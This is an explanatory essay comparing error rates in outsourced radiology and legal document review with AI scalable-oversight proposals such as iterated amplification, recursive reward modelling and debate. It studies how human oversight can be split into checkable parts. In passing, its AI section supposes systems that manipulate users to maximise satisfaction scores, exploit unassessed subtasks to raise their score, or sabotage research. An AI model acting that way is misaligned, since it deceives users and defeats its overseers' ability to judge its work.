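# What outsourced legal and radiology work teaches about splitting AI oversight into subtasks

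## What is outsourced, and what does it mean to split oversight into subtasks?

Teleradiology means reading medical scans away from the place that took them, often for another organisation. Document review means sorting documents in a lawsuit by whether one side must hand them to the other. Hospitals and law firms once did nearly all of this work themselves, but since about 2000 they have sent a growing share to outside readers, who see the scan or the email but never meet the patient or the client. Researchers have measured how often those readers make mistakes, so both trades have a long record of professional judgment split into parts.

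Some AI researchers want to do much the same thing on purpose. They expect AI systems to produce work that no single person can judge, and they hope people can still supervise it if the judgment is first split into pieces small enough to check. This splitting is called task decomposition, and combining the answers to the pieces into an answer to the whole is called recombination.

### One emergency scan

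In *Final Days for Preliminary Reads?*, a 2013 article in the magazine *Radiology Today*, Orenstein describes a patient who comes into an American emergency department at 2 a.m. with abdominal pain. The doctor on duty orders a CT scan, which uses X-rays to show the body in slices.

The order is a written request, which hospital staff process before anyone takes a picture. The Royal College of Radiologists describes the steps in Britain in *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025). Staff check that the doctor is entitled to request the scan, that the mandatory information is accurate, that this kind of scan suits the case, and that the request contains a question the scan could reasonably answer. The law requires a human to make this check for scans that use radiation. Staff then choose the imaging protocol, which is the way the pictures will be taken, and the patient goes into the scanner.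 The College insists that the requesting doctor must supply clear clinical information and a question, and that radiology staff should not try to guess either.

The images then go to whoever is reading that night. *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT*, a national audit of British scans from 2013 onwards, distinguishes three kinds of night reader: a registrar, who is a radiologist still in training; a consultant, who is a fully qualified specialist on the hospital's own staff; and an off-site radiologist who works for an outsourcing agency. The off-site radiologist is usually at consultant level but has no tie to the department and may not have trained in the United Kingdom.

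Off-site readers vary in how much patient information they can see. The Royal College of Radiologists, in its 2016 *Standards for the provision of teleradiology within the United Kingdom*, calls for them to have the same range of information as a reader in the hospital: clinical history, earlier scans and their reports, and laboratory results. Greg Rose, who ran a teleradiology company, told Orenstein that early remote readers in the United States had no access to earlier studies and no easy way to send a final report into the hospital's system.

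The remote reader writes a provisional report (Americans say preliminary), which is the first reading of the scan. The emergency doctor may call a surgeon or send the patient home on the basis of this report before anyone reviews it. It covers less than a full report. Michael Myers, co-founder of a night-reading company, told Orenstein that the aim is to find the acute problem and decide whether it needs immediate treatment. Many of the chronic conditions that would go into a final report can wait.

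In the morning a radiologist on site may read the scan again. In Orenstein's example this second reader writes the final report, with recommendations for follow-up. In Britain the second reader writes an addendum, a later report that confirms or corrects the provisional one. Only 1,256 of the 4,931 patients in *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT*, about a quarter, had an addendum on file, although some of the others had an on-site consultant as their first reader. Registrars can also ask a consultant before they issue a report. The auditors found a note of such a conversation in 179 of 887 registrar reports.

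Once a scan has been reported, somebody still has to read the report. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* asks for prompt notice from the imaging department, prompt acknowledgement and action from the doctor who requested the scan, and a system that finds unopened reports. The Royal College of Radiologists measures reporting time only until a report is ready for delivery, and warns that this does not mean a doctor has read and acted on it.

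### Why hospitals send scans out

Night work was a large part of the reason hospitals in the United States outsourced radiology. Myers recalled to Orenstein that before 2001, the on-call radiologists at one hospital had four or five cases a night and could sleep in between. By 2013, Myers's company was reading 30 to 40 cases a night for the same hospital.

That explains the remote reader, but it doesn't fully explain the second reading the next morning. The people Orenstein interviewed, most of whom ran teleradiology companies, disagreed about whether the second reading was worth having. Some called it duplicated work, while others valued having a second person check a scan that somebody had read at three in the morning. Money and competition also mattered, because insurers pay once per scan and local radiologists feared that a hospital that bought final reports at night would soon buy them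 during the day. In Rose's example, a local group might bill $45 for a scan and pay the night readers $35, leaving $10 for reading it again and carrying all the liability.

In Britain, the main pressure to outsource radiology is a shortage of radiologists. *UK radiology workforce gap widens*, a trade report on the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, puts the shortfall at 32% of the consultants the country needs, or more than 2,300 full-time posts. The College's preliminary figures from the same census show that £241 million of the £362 million spent on short-term fixes in 2025 went to private teleradiology companies. 90% of radiology leaders told the College they were concerned that outsourced reports need double-checking, which adds to their own teams' workload.

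### One document in a lawsuit

Suppose a company faces a lawsuit over a faulty pump, and one of its engineers once emailed a manager about the pump and copied the company's lawyer. In American litigation, and in somewhat different forms elsewhere, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The company's lawyers name the employees whose files matter. Technicians copy those employees' mailboxes, remove duplicates and load the rest onto a review platform, where the engineer's email ends up in a batch with a few hundred others.

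A first-level reviewer, often a contract lawyer hired by an agency for this one project, opens the batch and decides two main things about each document. The first is whether it is responsive, meaning that it falls within what the other side has asked for. The second is whether it is privileged, meaning that the company may withhold it as a protected communication, usually between lawyer and client. The lawyer's name in the copy line doesn't settle the privilege question, because the engineer may have wanted legal advice or may only have been keeping the lawyer informed. Reviewers may also tag a document with the case issues it relates to.

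How much the reviewer knows about the lawsuit depends on who organised the review. *The Changing Face of Managed Document Review*, an undated CCBJ article that promotes the review company RVM, reports that reviewers on cheap reviews got a printed protocol and, at best, a half-hour talk from the law firm on the background. On better reviews, a manager answers questions, passes the hard ones to the law firm, and gives all the emails in a thread to the same reviewer so that the exchange makes sense.

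The quality check comes next. Reviewers at this level re-read a random sample to estimate the error rate, and the manager runs targeted searches on terms that have caused mistakes before. Software can flag near-identical documents that two reviewers tagged differently. It can also flag messages sent to an outside address, since sharing a communication with a third party can end its privilege. Lawyers at the firm review the privilege decisions, and the team lists the withheld documents in a privilege log, so the other side knows they exist without seeing their contents. The team then hands over every responsive document that isn't privileged. This step is called production, and a document is hard to take back once the opposing lawyers have read it.

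Law firms used to give this whole job to associates, their salaried junior lawyers. Philip Algieri and Robert Coppola describe how that changed in a chapter of Globe Law and Business' *International E-Discovery* (2018), though they work for the review company QuisLex and so have a stake in the story. Associates who had read the documents knew the facts when it was time to question witnesses, but by the early 2000s the volume of electronic files had made associates too expensive for many clients. Firms hired cheaper staff lawyers, then temporary contract lawyers through agencies. In the mid-2000s, companies began to offer "managed review", in which the outside provider also trains the reviewers to a standard protocol, designs the workflow and runs the quality checks. Much of that work went to India, the Philippines and South Africa. According to Algieri and Coppola, the law firm still explains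 the case to the team, answers its questions, looks over its work and keeps the strategic decisions.

Richard Susskind, a British writer on the legal profession, made the general case for dividing up legal work in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008) and again in *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013). He argued that a lawyer can split a legal matter into tasks and ask who could do each one well enough for the least money, so one firm need not handle the whole matter as a single piece of craft work. He divided litigation into tasks such as document review, legal research, disclosure, project management, strategy, negotiation and advocacy. An outsourcing company or software might take the routine tasks, while the client pays a leading firm only for those that need its judgment. Susskind called this multi-sourcing. Project management is on the list because the client still wants one outcome, so somebody has to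 coordinate the tasks and combine the results.

### The supervision problem for AI

Training an AI system on a task requires a way to score its attempts. The rules provide the score in the board game Go, while people provide it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some other tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge it. Waiting for the outcome is possible but can take years. Scoring a convenient substitute is quicker, but a system that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate them.

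Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Its example is a language model trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a great deal of debunked research and social media chatter. The challenge is for people with no medical training, and no clinician to ask, to get only the sound advice out of it.

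*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces an older definition, which concerns how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight, to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The difference matters for a comparison with radiology and law because supervisors are short of time under the older definition, as British radiology departments are, but short of ability under the newer one.

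The proposals that follow rest on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that many workers can do hard reasoning together even if each sees only a small, self-contained piece. The research organisation Ought, which coined much of the vocabulary, asks in *Factored Cognition* whether "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture can add up to the solution of a difficult problem. Ought suggests imagining the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could not answer one about an unfamiliar branch of physics in that time. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of 2023 course notes, extends the thought experiment by giving you 100 assistants with 15 minutes each, then giving each assistant 100 more. The bottom level then has 10,000 people, each working for at most 15 minutes. It is an open question whether all these people could answer the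 physics question together.

### Three ways to split a judgment

Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns that picture into a training method. A person, H, receives a question Q, thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and has a copy of the AI agent, X, answer it. H repeats this a fixed number of times, then uses the subanswers to write the answer A. The pair working together is called Amplify^H(X), and X trains on the pair's answers until it can give similar ones alone. At first X answers at random, so H does all the work. Once X has learned to answer easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into easy ones, X learns those too, and the process repeats. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices of subquestions and final answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.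 In the paper's worked example, H compares two designs for a transit system and might split the question into usefulness, cost and possible risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The standard for a good answer comes from how H weighs the subanswers, not from an outside source, and weighing a cheaper line against a more reliable one requires a value judgment.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, split up the evaluation of an agent's work but not the work itself. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well with the predictor. This fails when the user can't tell good work from bad. In recursive reward modelling, an earlier agent, A₍ₖ₋₁₎, helps the user judge the next one, Aₖ. Suppose Aₖ writes fantasy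 novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so the assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar, follows how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose, and the user relies on those notes to give feedback. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistant to do them in the same way. The method relies on evaluation being easier than production for most tasks of interest. The subtasks must also cover the whole evaluation, because if no one assesses the dialogue, Aₖ can write it in whatever way raises its score elsewhere. Leike and colleagues compare the method to a company in which managers judge only the people who report to them.

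In debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two opposed AI agents do the splitting. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. For example, when asked where the judge should go on holiday, one agent, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge follows only one branch. The hope is that a strong opponent will always steer towards the weakest point, so that one branch is evidence about the whole tree. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving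 and colleagues call their central claim and regard as an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple arithmetic example. Alice states how many prime numbers there are in a range of about a million. If her figure is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false, and Bob says which half. Alice divides that half again. After twenty rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who checks an answer directly can handle problems in the class NP. The same judge watching a perfectly played debate can handle those in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much larger class. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained agents don't play perfectly.

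Researchers are still discussing all three proposals. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, name them as the leading examples of a plan in which people check the easier subtasks and their judgments pass up to the main task, though they doubt that the existing versions can recombine answers that are uncertain in related ways. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what one would have to establish to argue that an AI research agent trained by debate will not sabotage its company's research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI laboratory putting such a protocol into production.

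The hospital, the law firm and the AI proposals share the same four roles. The table lists them for iterated amplification. In recursive reward modelling, the user splits the evaluation into parts, earlier agents do the parts, and the user recombines them. In debate, the two agents choose which part to examine and check each other, and the judge decides.

| Role | Emergency scan | Lawsuit | Iterated amplification |
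|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | The emergency doctor, who writes the question, and the hospital, which decides who reads at night | The law firm, often with a managed review provider, through the review protocol and the batches | The person, who chooses the subquestions |
| Who does a part | The remote radiologist, who writes the provisional report | The first-level reviewer, who tags each document | Copies of the AI agent, which answer one subquestion each |
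| Who checks it | An on-site radiologist, who may write an addendum, often after treatment has begun | Quality-control reviewers, the review manager and lawyers at the firm | The person, on reading the subanswers; the basic scheme has no separate checker |
| Who recombines | The emergency doctor or surgeon, who sets the report beside the examination and blood tests | The law firm, which approves the production and builds the case | The person, who writes the answer on which the agent then trains |

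## Do radiologists make more errors when they read scans remotely?

Some remote services do make more errors than hospital staff, but there is little good evidence that distance is the cause. Two large studies compared remote and on-site reading directly, with different results. In a British audit, off-site radiologists had almost three times the major error rate of the hospitals' own consultants. In a German network, where the same radiologists read both local and remote scans, their error rates on the two were about equal.

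Researchers can't observe errors directly, so they count discrepancies, which are disagreements between a report and whatever the study treats as the right answer (the reference standard). The standard is usually another radiologist's opinion and occasionally what surgeons found when they operated, and the choice strongly affects the measured rate. Published rates of major discrepancy in remote reports run from about one in 700 to one in ten, and much of that spread comes from how thoroughly someone checked the reports.

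### The British audit

For the national audit *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT*, Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues (2017) asked radiology departments to go back to January 2013 and pull the records of adults scanned at night or over a weekend for pain not caused by an injury. Each department was to include the first 25 patients who then had a laparotomy (surgery to open the abdomen) and the first 25 who did not. Of 188 departments, 109 sent data.

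A consultant on each hospital's staff acted as auditor. Auditors were instructed to look at the images first, without the original report or its author's name, and then to read the report and record any disagreement. If the disagreement looked major, the instructions recommended that a second on-site consultant review the case so the two could reach a consensus. A discrepancy was major if it changed, or could change, the diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the share of provisional reports with a major discrepancy.

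| First reader | Patients without laparotomy | Patients with laparotomy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site consultant | 2.4% (36 of 1,471) | 3.9% (49 of 1,263) | 3.1% (85 of 2,734) |
| Registrar (trainee) | 2.8% (25 of 887) | 6.3% (56 of 882) | 4.6% (81 of 1,769) |
| Off-site radiologist | 5.2% (11 of 210) | 12.7% (23 of 181) | 8.7% (34 of 391) |

The audit's target was under 5% for consultants, on site or off, and under 10% for trainees. Only the off-site readers missed it. After Howlett and colleagues adjusted for the mix of surgical and non-surgical patients, an off-site report was 2.81 times as likely as an on-site consultant's to contain a major discrepancy (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 4.51). The paper's text mistakenly describes this figure as a comparison with trainees. Its table of risk ratios uses on-site consultants as the baseline, and the ratio of off-site readers to trainees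 works out at about 1.95.

Off-site readers did worse than trainees, which is odd because most of the off-site readers were consultants or the equivalent. Inexperience therefore can't be a simple explanation for the difference.

One possible explanation is that the auditors belonged to one of the three groups they were judging. Colleagues in a department tend to word their reports alike and to agree on which findings matter, so an auditor might accept a colleague's report but mark down a stranger's report that gave much the same reading. Looking at the images blind only partly prevents this, because the auditor still had to read the report before deciding whether it was discrepant, and an agency's report may be easy to recognise.

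The auditors also compared each surgical patient's report with the laparotomy findings, a reference standard that depends less on radiologists' habits. On-site consultants' reports matched 88.9% of the time, trainees' reports 83.7% and off-site reports 78.9%. The order is the same as before, but the gap is smaller. Off-site readers disagreed with the surgeon 1.9 times as often as on-site consultants did, compared with 3.3 times as often with the auditor for the same kind of patient. So the off-site readers probably were worse, though perhaps by less than the headline ratio suggests.

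Surgery also revealed problems that the auditors had missed. Among surgical patients with no addendum on file, the auditors agreed with 1,557 provisional reports, but 134 of those (nearly 9%) didn't match what the surgeon found during the laparotomy. Some patients' disease may have changed between the scan and the operation.

Howlett and colleagues list plausible reasons why an off-site reader might do worse: heavy workload, fatigue, scans outside the reader's specialty, limited clinical information, no earlier images, and no contact with the surgeons. Several of these come with distance, but others come with working for a busy agency and could also affect a radiologist inside the hospital. The audit has no measurements that would separate the two kinds. It also rests on only 34 major discrepancies among off-site reports, and the hospitals chose which scans to send out.

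### The same radiologists, near and far

The on-call radiologist at the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany, reads that hospital's night and weekend scans and the scans from eight smaller hospitals. In *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used this arrangement to compare on-site and remote reports from the same group of radiologists. Twenty radiologists did both kinds of work over 21 months, and trainees wrote about 70% of the reports in each group.

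In-house and remote readings differed in the information available to the radiologist. For an in-house scan, the radiologist could open the patient's earlier images and clinical records, and could talk to the patient. For a remote scan, the radiologist had a written request and could phone the referring doctor and the technician, but couldn't open earlier images because the hospitals didn't share an archive. Storjohann and colleagues expected the remote reports to need more correction.

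On the next working day, an attending radiologist, roughly the equivalent of a British consultant, proofread every report. Two senior radiologists then compared the original and proofread versions and graded each change. Clinically important errors included missing a fracture and misjudging the age of a stroke. Clinically important changes occurred in 335 of 5,509 in-house reports (6.1%) and 98 of 1,700 remote ones (5.8%). Given these sample sizes, the true remote rate is unlikely to have been more than about one percentage point higher than the in-house rate. In the British audit, the gap between off-site readers and on-site consultants was 5.6 percentage points.

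This is good evidence that moving a competent radiologist away from the patient doesn't cause many errors that a colleague can spot the next morning. It is much weaker evidence that missing information does no harm, because the person checking was probably missing it too. Suppose a head scan shows a dark patch that could be a fresh stroke or the scar of an old one. An earlier scan would often settle the question, but the radiologist on call in Greifswald couldn't open it. The attending who proofread the report worked in the same hospital and presumably couldn't open it either. If both made the same wrong guess, the study recorded agreement. For in-house patients, the attending could look up the old scan and correct the report. The study could therefore have missed the very errors that Storjohann and colleagues had expected to find.

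Another problem is that the team had to drop any scan whose report was edited during the night, because the new version overwrote the old one. That removed 234 in-house reports (3.9%) but only 21 remote ones (1.2%). Storjohann and colleagues attribute the imbalance to immediate feedback from clinicians in the building, which led radiologists to change more in-house reports before morning. If those edits fixed mistakes, the error rate for in-house first drafts was higher than 6.1%. In the extreme case, where every edited report had contained a clinically important error, the rates would be 9.9% in-house and 6.9% remote. But the same edits would also mean that working on site gets errors fixed within hours, an advantage the comparison leaves out.

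Greifswald is also a mild case of remote reading. German law allows teleradiology mainly at night, on weekends and on holidays, and requires the radiologist to be able to reach the patient's hospital within about 45 to 60 minutes. The Greifswald radiologists were reading for smaller hospitals nearby, and a British hospital that buys overnight cover from an agency may be getting a quite different service.

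### Smaller studies

An audit at Ealing Hospital in London seems to show the opposite of the British result. Surgeons there had noticed an unusual number of operations that found nothing wrong. *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT* (Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues, 2024) compared what surgeons found in seven months of emergency abdominal operations with the CT reports. In-house consultants reported scans during the day, and the teleradiology company Medica reported them out of hours. Two senior surgeons judged whether a discrepancy was major, meaning that an error in the report had led to wrong surgical management that harmed the patient.

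The paper gives discrepancy rates of 5.6% for remote reports and 9.9% for in-house ones. Both are wrong, because Redman and colleagues divided each group's errors by all 71 scans instead of by the number that group had reported. Their table shows errors in 4 of 40 remote reports (10.0%) and 7 of 31 in-house reports (22.6%). The corrected gap is larger, but with only eleven errors in total it isn't statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.19). The audit also covers only patients who had surgery, so it leaves out cases where a report wrongly reassured the doctors and the patient went home.

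A study led by the emergency physician Timothy Platts-Mills, which appeared in print in 2010, examined outsourced overnight readings at a trauma centre in Fresno, California. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology interpretations may differ from final reads*, the hospital's radiologists reread 550 common CT scans the next day and had major disagreements with the teleradiologist on 32 of them, or 5.8%. Platts-Mills and colleagues attributed only eight of the 32 to a misinterpretation by the teleradiologist, and one of those eight led to an adverse event. Counting only those eight, the remote error rate was about 1.5%.

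The Fresno study had no on-site group working the same nights, so it can't show whether on-site readers would have done better. Platts-Mills wanted to know how often an emergency doctor would act on a reading that the hospital later changed. Emergency doctors had suspected that teleradiologists called too many things abnormal, causing healthy people to be admitted. Only two of the 550 scans had a major discrepancy that led to an inappropriate admission, and the in-house radiologists wrongly called things abnormal about as often as the teleradiologists.

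*Discrepancy rates of preliminary and final reports for after-hours pediatric teleradiology interpretations* (Pfeifer and Dinh, 2021) covers 8,778 consecutive overnight reports at an American children's hospital. Every remote reader had trained in paediatric radiology. In the morning, a local paediatric radiologist or neuroradiologist read each scan again with the remote report in view. They disagreed with 14.4% of the reports and called 1.6% actionable, meaning that the correction would change the patient's management.

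*Overnight radiology resident discrepancies at a large pediatric hospital* (Dinh, Yazdani and colleagues, 2022) found major discrepancies in 1.82% of the CT scans that trainees read overnight on site. The actionable rate for CT scans in the remote series works out to about 1.9%. The definitions may not match exactly, but these rates don't suggest that reading scans remotely leads to more errors.

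### How the search for errors moves the rate

The largest dataset comes from Virtual Radiologic (vRad), a US teleradiology company. In *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,883,980 scans for which vRad wrote a preliminary report between 2012 and 2016 and the client hospital then wrote a final one. They counted 8,444 major discrepancies, a rate of 0.14%, which is about a fortieth of the rate in Fresno and a sixtieth of the rate for off-site readers in the British audit.

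The vRad and Fresno studies counted errors differently, so their results don't show that vRad's radiologists were forty times as good. According to Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations*, which covers a sister study of the same vRad scans, on-site radiologists at the client hospitals reported discrepancies voluntarily, and a company committee then decided which ones were major. If a hospital radiologist corrected a report without reporting the discrepancy, it was missing from the data. In Fresno, researchers classified every scan in the sample.

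The table sets the remote results side by side, with the on-site figures where a study had them.

| Study | Who looked for errors | What counted | Remote reports | On-site reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redman and colleagues | Two surgeons, using operation findings | Wrong surgical management that caused harm | 10.0% | 22.6% |
| Howlett and colleagues | On-site consultant, images before report | Actual or potential change in diagnosis or treatment | 8.7% | 3.1% (consultants), 4.6% (trainees) |
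| Storjohann and colleagues | Attending who proofread the report next day | Clinically important change | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Platts-Mills, in Diagnostic Imaging | In-house radiologist who could see the report | Major disagreement | 5.8% | No comparison |
| Pfeifer and Dinh | Local radiologist who could see the report | Change in management | 1.6% | No comparison |
| Zhou and colleagues | Client hospitals, if they chose to report | Major, in the company committee's view | 0.14% | No comparison |

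Error rates for remote reading differ about seventyfold between the top and bottom of the table, while the largest gap between remote and on-site reading within any one study is less than threefold. Other evidence suggests that differences in how the studies searched for errors explain much of the seventyfold range, but not all of it, because the studies also differ in their patients and their definitions of an error.

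Health Imaging's *Reference ranges identified for discrepancy rates in adult CT studies* describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies of CT reports. The pooled rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the checking radiologist could see the first report and 12.1% when the checker could not. Anchoring is one likely reason, since a radiologist who has just read "no acute abnormality" may look less hard or settle a doubtful case in the first reader's favour. The studies with blinded checkers may also have used harder scans, so hiding the report may not explain the whole sixfold difference. Still, that difference is twice the size of the effect of being off site in the British audit.

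Individual checkers differ almost as much. In the paediatric series, 15 local radiologists rated the reports, and one marked a discrepancy in 4.8% of cases while another did so in 32.8%. Discrepancy rates for the 16 remote readers they were judging ranged only from 8.8% to 22.4%, and several of those readers had few scans. Some of the variation among raters may reflect the kinds of scan they checked, since some were neuroradiologists. But a hospital that used these figures to grade its teleradiologists would have been measuring differences among its own staff at least as much.

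The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, reviewed 993 overnight scans that trainees had read in Nottingham in 2022. Consultants had changed something in 14.5% of the reports. In 5.6% of reports the change could have altered the patient's immediate management, and in 1.8% the trainee had missed or misread something critical. Any of the three figures could be quoted as the error rate. The 5.6% figure is close to the remote rates from Fresno and Greifswald, although the Nottingham trainees were all reading on site.

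Software can now look for errors that no colleague has reported. vRad runs AI models on its scans and sends a case to its quality committee when a model detects something that the written report doesn't mention. *AI Quality Assurance Models Saving Lives and Millions in Avoided Med-Mal*, an undated promotional article from vRad, combines these findings with hospital feedback and malpractice claims. It estimates that vRad's radiologists miss 1% of aortic dissections (tears in the body's main artery) and 49% of spinal epidural fluid collections, which can press on the spinal cord.

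vRad also advertises 99.87% accuracy, or 1.3 major misses per 1,000 reads. Both claims can be true. Epidural collections are rare, so radiologists could miss half of them and hardly affect a rate that divides by every scan. At 6.7 million reads a year, 1.3 per 1,000 is still roughly 8,700 major misses.

The miss rate also depends on the denominator in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a study of 4,946 emergency head scans from 18 hospitals in a teleradiology network. Researchers ran commercial AI software on the scans and asked a neuroradiologist to settle every case where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed. The reports had missed 29 haemorrhages, which is 10.9% of all identified haemorrhages but only 0.6% of the scans. Nobody checked for bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed, so the true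 figures could be higher.

### Skill, specialty, hour and difficulty

Seniority explains little of the difference in error rates. In the meta-analysis of CT studies, staff radiologists had a major discrepancy rate of 2.9% and trainees 2.2%. Pfeifer and Dinh found no relationship between years of experience and error rates among their remote readers. In Nottingham, the trainees' seniority made no significant difference either, though Dean and colleagues note that senior trainees may take the harder scans.

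The evidence on whether specialists make fewer errors is mixed. The study of the vRad data in Applied Radiology compared readers' performance on scans that did and did not match their fellowship, the extra training that American radiologists take in one area. The match made no difference for common scans. For advanced scans, the major discrepancy rate was 1.45 times as high when the reader was a specialist in that area. Specialist training is unlikely to make people worse at their specialty. Specialists may get the most difficult cases, or hospitals may take more trouble over reporting errors in those scans. In the British audit, on-site consultants with an interest in the gut had a 28% lower risk of major discrepancy than other consultants, but the confidence interval ran from 57% lower to 21% higher.

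The contrast is sharper for children's scans. Pfeifer and Dinh cite a 2012 study of children who had scans at non-paediatric institutions and then moved to a children's hospital, where specialists read the scans again. The specialists had actionable disagreements with 12.6% of the neurological readings and 32.6% of the others. For paediatric specialists working remotely, the rate was 1.6%. Children who need a transfer are a difficult group, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume a nearby generalist is safer than a distant specialist. Second opinions in general produce a lot of disagreement. Yee, in *Second image interpretations change patient management*, reports discrepancies in 28.3% of CT scans that got a second reading.

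Hospitals mostly buy remote cover for the night, so the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effect of the hour. The British and German studies largely avoid this problem by using only out-of-hours scans. But at Ealing, the in-house consultants worked days and Medica worked nights, which should have favoured the in-house readers. In the vRad data, major discrepancies in advanced scans rose from 0.15% by day to 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common scans the rates were nearly flat, at 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. Zhou and colleagues also give a risk ratio of 0.57 for the common-scan comparison, which the raw rates alone can't produce. Dean and colleagues found no significant pattern by the hour in Nottingham, but with 993 scans spread over 13 hourly blocks, they could easily have missed a modest one.

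The effect of case difficulty may be the hardest to separate from the effect of reading remotely. In the meta-analysis, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.8% for head scans and 2.6% for abdominal scans. In the British audit, the rate was twice as high in patients who needed a laparotomy as in those who didn't. Even in Greifswald, where the same radiologists read both sets of scans, head scans made up 62% of the remote work and 50% of the in-house work, and the university hospital had a larger share of patients with multiple injuries. That mix probably made the remote work a little easier. None of these researchers assigned scans at random, so an agency will look careless if a hospital sends it only the difficult scans, and may look excellent if a small hospital sends it everything.

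## How accurately do outsourced reviewers sort legal documents?

Outsourced reviewers often miss a large share of the documents they are looking for, and the share depends heavily on the other side's request. In the best-documented test, lawyers working for review companies would have found 79% of the responsive documents for one request, 37% for another and 25% for a third. There is no good evidence that law firms do better. When one company had five outside providers and two law firms review the same documents, the company decided that neither firm's answers were reliable enough to grade the others.

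Accuracy is harder to measure in legal review than in radiology. Surgeons sometimes find out whether a scan report was right, but whether an email is responsive is a lawyer's judgment, so researchers have mostly measured how often reviewers agree. They have also focused on responsiveness, and none of the studies below scored decisions about privilege, where a mistake can harm the client more.

### Why high agreement can mean little

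Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant, and two teams review it independently. Each team finds 70 of the relevant documents and wrongly marks 45 of the other 900, or 5%. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a team found, so each team's recall is 70%. Precision is the share of marked documents that really are relevant, which here is 70 out of 115, or 61%. On average, the two sets of decisions will combine like this:

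| | Relevant documents | Other documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams mark it relevant | 49 | 2.25 | 51.25 |
| Only one team does | 42 | 85.5 | 127.5 |
| Neither does | 9 | 812.25 | 821.25 |

The teams agree on 872.5 documents, or about 87%, but most of that agreement comes from irrelevant documents that both teams passed over. Overlap leaves those documents out. It is the number of documents that both teams marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one team marked relevant. Here the overlap is 51.25 out of 178.75, or about 29%.

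Two teams that each marked 115 documents at random would still agree on about 80% of the collection. Researchers often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two teams in the example have a kappa of 0.37.

Neither overlap nor kappa measures accuracy. If both teams had missed the same 30 of 100 relevant documents and wrongly marked the same 45 others as relevant, their overlap would be 100% but their recall would still be 70%. Overlap also tends to fall when relevant documents are rare, because wrong marks then make up more of the total, so it is risky to compare overlap figures from different cases.

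### When new teams redo a review

When Verizon bought another telephone company, MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents about the deal. Verizon had 225 lawyers review 1.6 million documents. The work ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months and cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

About two years later, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two new teams review a random sample of 5,000 of those documents (*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, 2009). Each team had five experienced reviewers from a company that specialises in this work, and neither team knew what the original lawyers had decided.

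The new teams agreed with the original lawyers on 76% and 72% of the documents, and with each other on 70%. The original lawyers had marked 9.8% of the sample as responsive, so a team that marked no documents responsive would have agreed with them on 90%. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) calculated from the published counts that each new team's overlap with the original review was about 16%, and that the new teams' overlap with each other was 28%.

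The groups clearly drew the line in different places, since the new teams marked 24% and 29% of the sample as responsive. To settle the 1,487 documents on which the new teams disagreed, Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's three authors, chose between them. Grossman and Cormack then used the settled decisions as a reference standard, and compared the results with those from using the original review as the standard:

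| | Recall, settled decisions | Precision, settled decisions | Recall, original review | Precision, original review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 77% | 61% | 49% | 20% |
| Team B | 84% | 56% | 54% | 18% |

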